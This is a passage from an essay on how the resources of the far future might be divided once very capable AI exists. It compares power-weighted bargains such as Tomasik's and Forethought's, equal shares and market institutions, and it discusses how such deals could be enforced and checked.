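Honest reports don't help if the people who build the AI would rather keep everything. Tomasik thinks any compromise has to reflect each side's power. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it. Each side has an even chance of controlling the first very capable AI, so it expects 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the welfarists remove only the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, and partly replace them with robots, both sides might get 60.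 But with odds of 80 to 20, the weaker side would accept anything above 20. Tomasik says people may dislike this, but there seems to be no way around it.

Forethought describes a situation in which rival powers would have reason to share. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000. Both would prefer the split to the gamble as long as neither's chance of winning exceeds about 92%. The gains from a deal shrink as the likely winner becomes clear, so Forethought argues that the powers should agree early.

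Under these numbers, equal division among people can also beat the gamble. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so their equal share would be about 400 units, four times what the gamble is worth. The United States would do better with worldwide equal shares than with the contest until its chance of winning passed about 65%. But it would prefer half of everything to 4%, and China would prefer half to its roughly 17%. People in countries with no chance of winning have nothing to offer the two powers. Uncertainty about who will lead can make the rivals share with each other, but they would include everyone else only out of moral conviction or under pressure.

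The argument also depends on how a party values large amounts. A party that values every unit equally values the gamble at about 5,000 and gains almost nothing from the even split. Tomasik describes an agent that would rather fight, because it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. It values an even chance of all the matter $M$ at $M^2/2$ and a guaranteed half at $M^2/4$. A party that wanted matter for a private black hole would also prefer the gamble to a guaranteed half, but it would have a peaceful alternative. If two such parties pooled their matter and divided the entropy budget, each would get $M^2/2$, the same as from the gamble, without the losses from fighting.

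Another advantage of equal shares is that people can check them. A deal based on power requires agreement on who would win, and Tomasik notes that each side may have a different estimate and a reason to exaggerate its strength. If two sides each think they have a 70% chance of winning and value every unit of resources equally, together they demand 140% of the resources. Equal shares require a census and an inventory, though the inventory is complicated by differences in value between galaxies. Afterwards, people can compare their own share with their neighbours' without knowing what the neighbours value.

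A rule that is easy to check can settle a choice among deals that strong parties would all accept, though being easy to check doesn't make the rule attractive to them. In Forethought's example with even odds, each power would rather accept any split that gives it more than 1% of the resources than enter the contest. Relative strength doesn't determine whether a power gets 2% or 98%, but a simple rule could.

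The deal would then have to hold after one side pulled ahead. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow at the same pace and punish small violations, let AI systems retaliate automatically, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. It is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but it worries that a rival could build a decisive technology in secret. Time-limited deals require less trust, but they encourage each side to arm before the next negotiation.

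### End states and institutions

Goldstein and Salib think that choosing good institutions matters more than imagining the best end state. In their example, Karl Marx saw real pressures on wages and concentration of capital, but he didn't foresee how democracies would respond. No nineteenth-century planner could have guessed that the successors of coal miners would be ultrasound technicians. By this standard, computed trade is the wrong kind of proposal because it fixes the result in advance.

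They also object to equal shares with actual trade. They argue that markets move resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first, and note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. In their view, splitting resources among everyone makes deals expensive and lets individual owners hold out for more. They prefer clear, medium-sized holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first.

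This objection seems weak for the far future, partly by their own reasoning. They expect AI to make deals very easy, and they cite the idea that the main remaining question would then be who starts with what. If so, small holdings would be easy to combine, and starting shares would matter more than they do now. A galaxy may end up with whoever will pay the most for it, but the payment goes to the first owner, and someone who starts with nothing can't bid. Goldstein and Salib would correct such inequality through democratic taxes and transfers, which works only if the first arrivals keep obeying the voters.

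Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfect AI planner couldn't improve on a market that has no market failures, because the market's result is already efficient. An AI that computed the CEEI would match that market, so the argument doesn't favour either computed or actual trade. When people share moral goals or abhor what others do with their galaxies, the market fails, and an AI that compared whole outcomes could do better. On shared goals, Goldstein and Salib reply that elected leaders need the support of so many people that public goods are the cheapest way to win it.

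People who choose an institution still have to predict its results. Postlewaite and Schmeidler recall that the delegates who wrote the American constitution spent much of their time disagreeing about what a given set of rules would lead to, rather than about which outcomes they wanted.

An AI could also compute a division once and then let people trade from it. If it had judged their values correctly, hardly anyone would want to trade at first, because the division would already be efficient. Many early trades would mean that the AI had made mistakes, that people's present values differed from their idealized ones, or that others had persuaded them to trade, and it would be hard to tell which.
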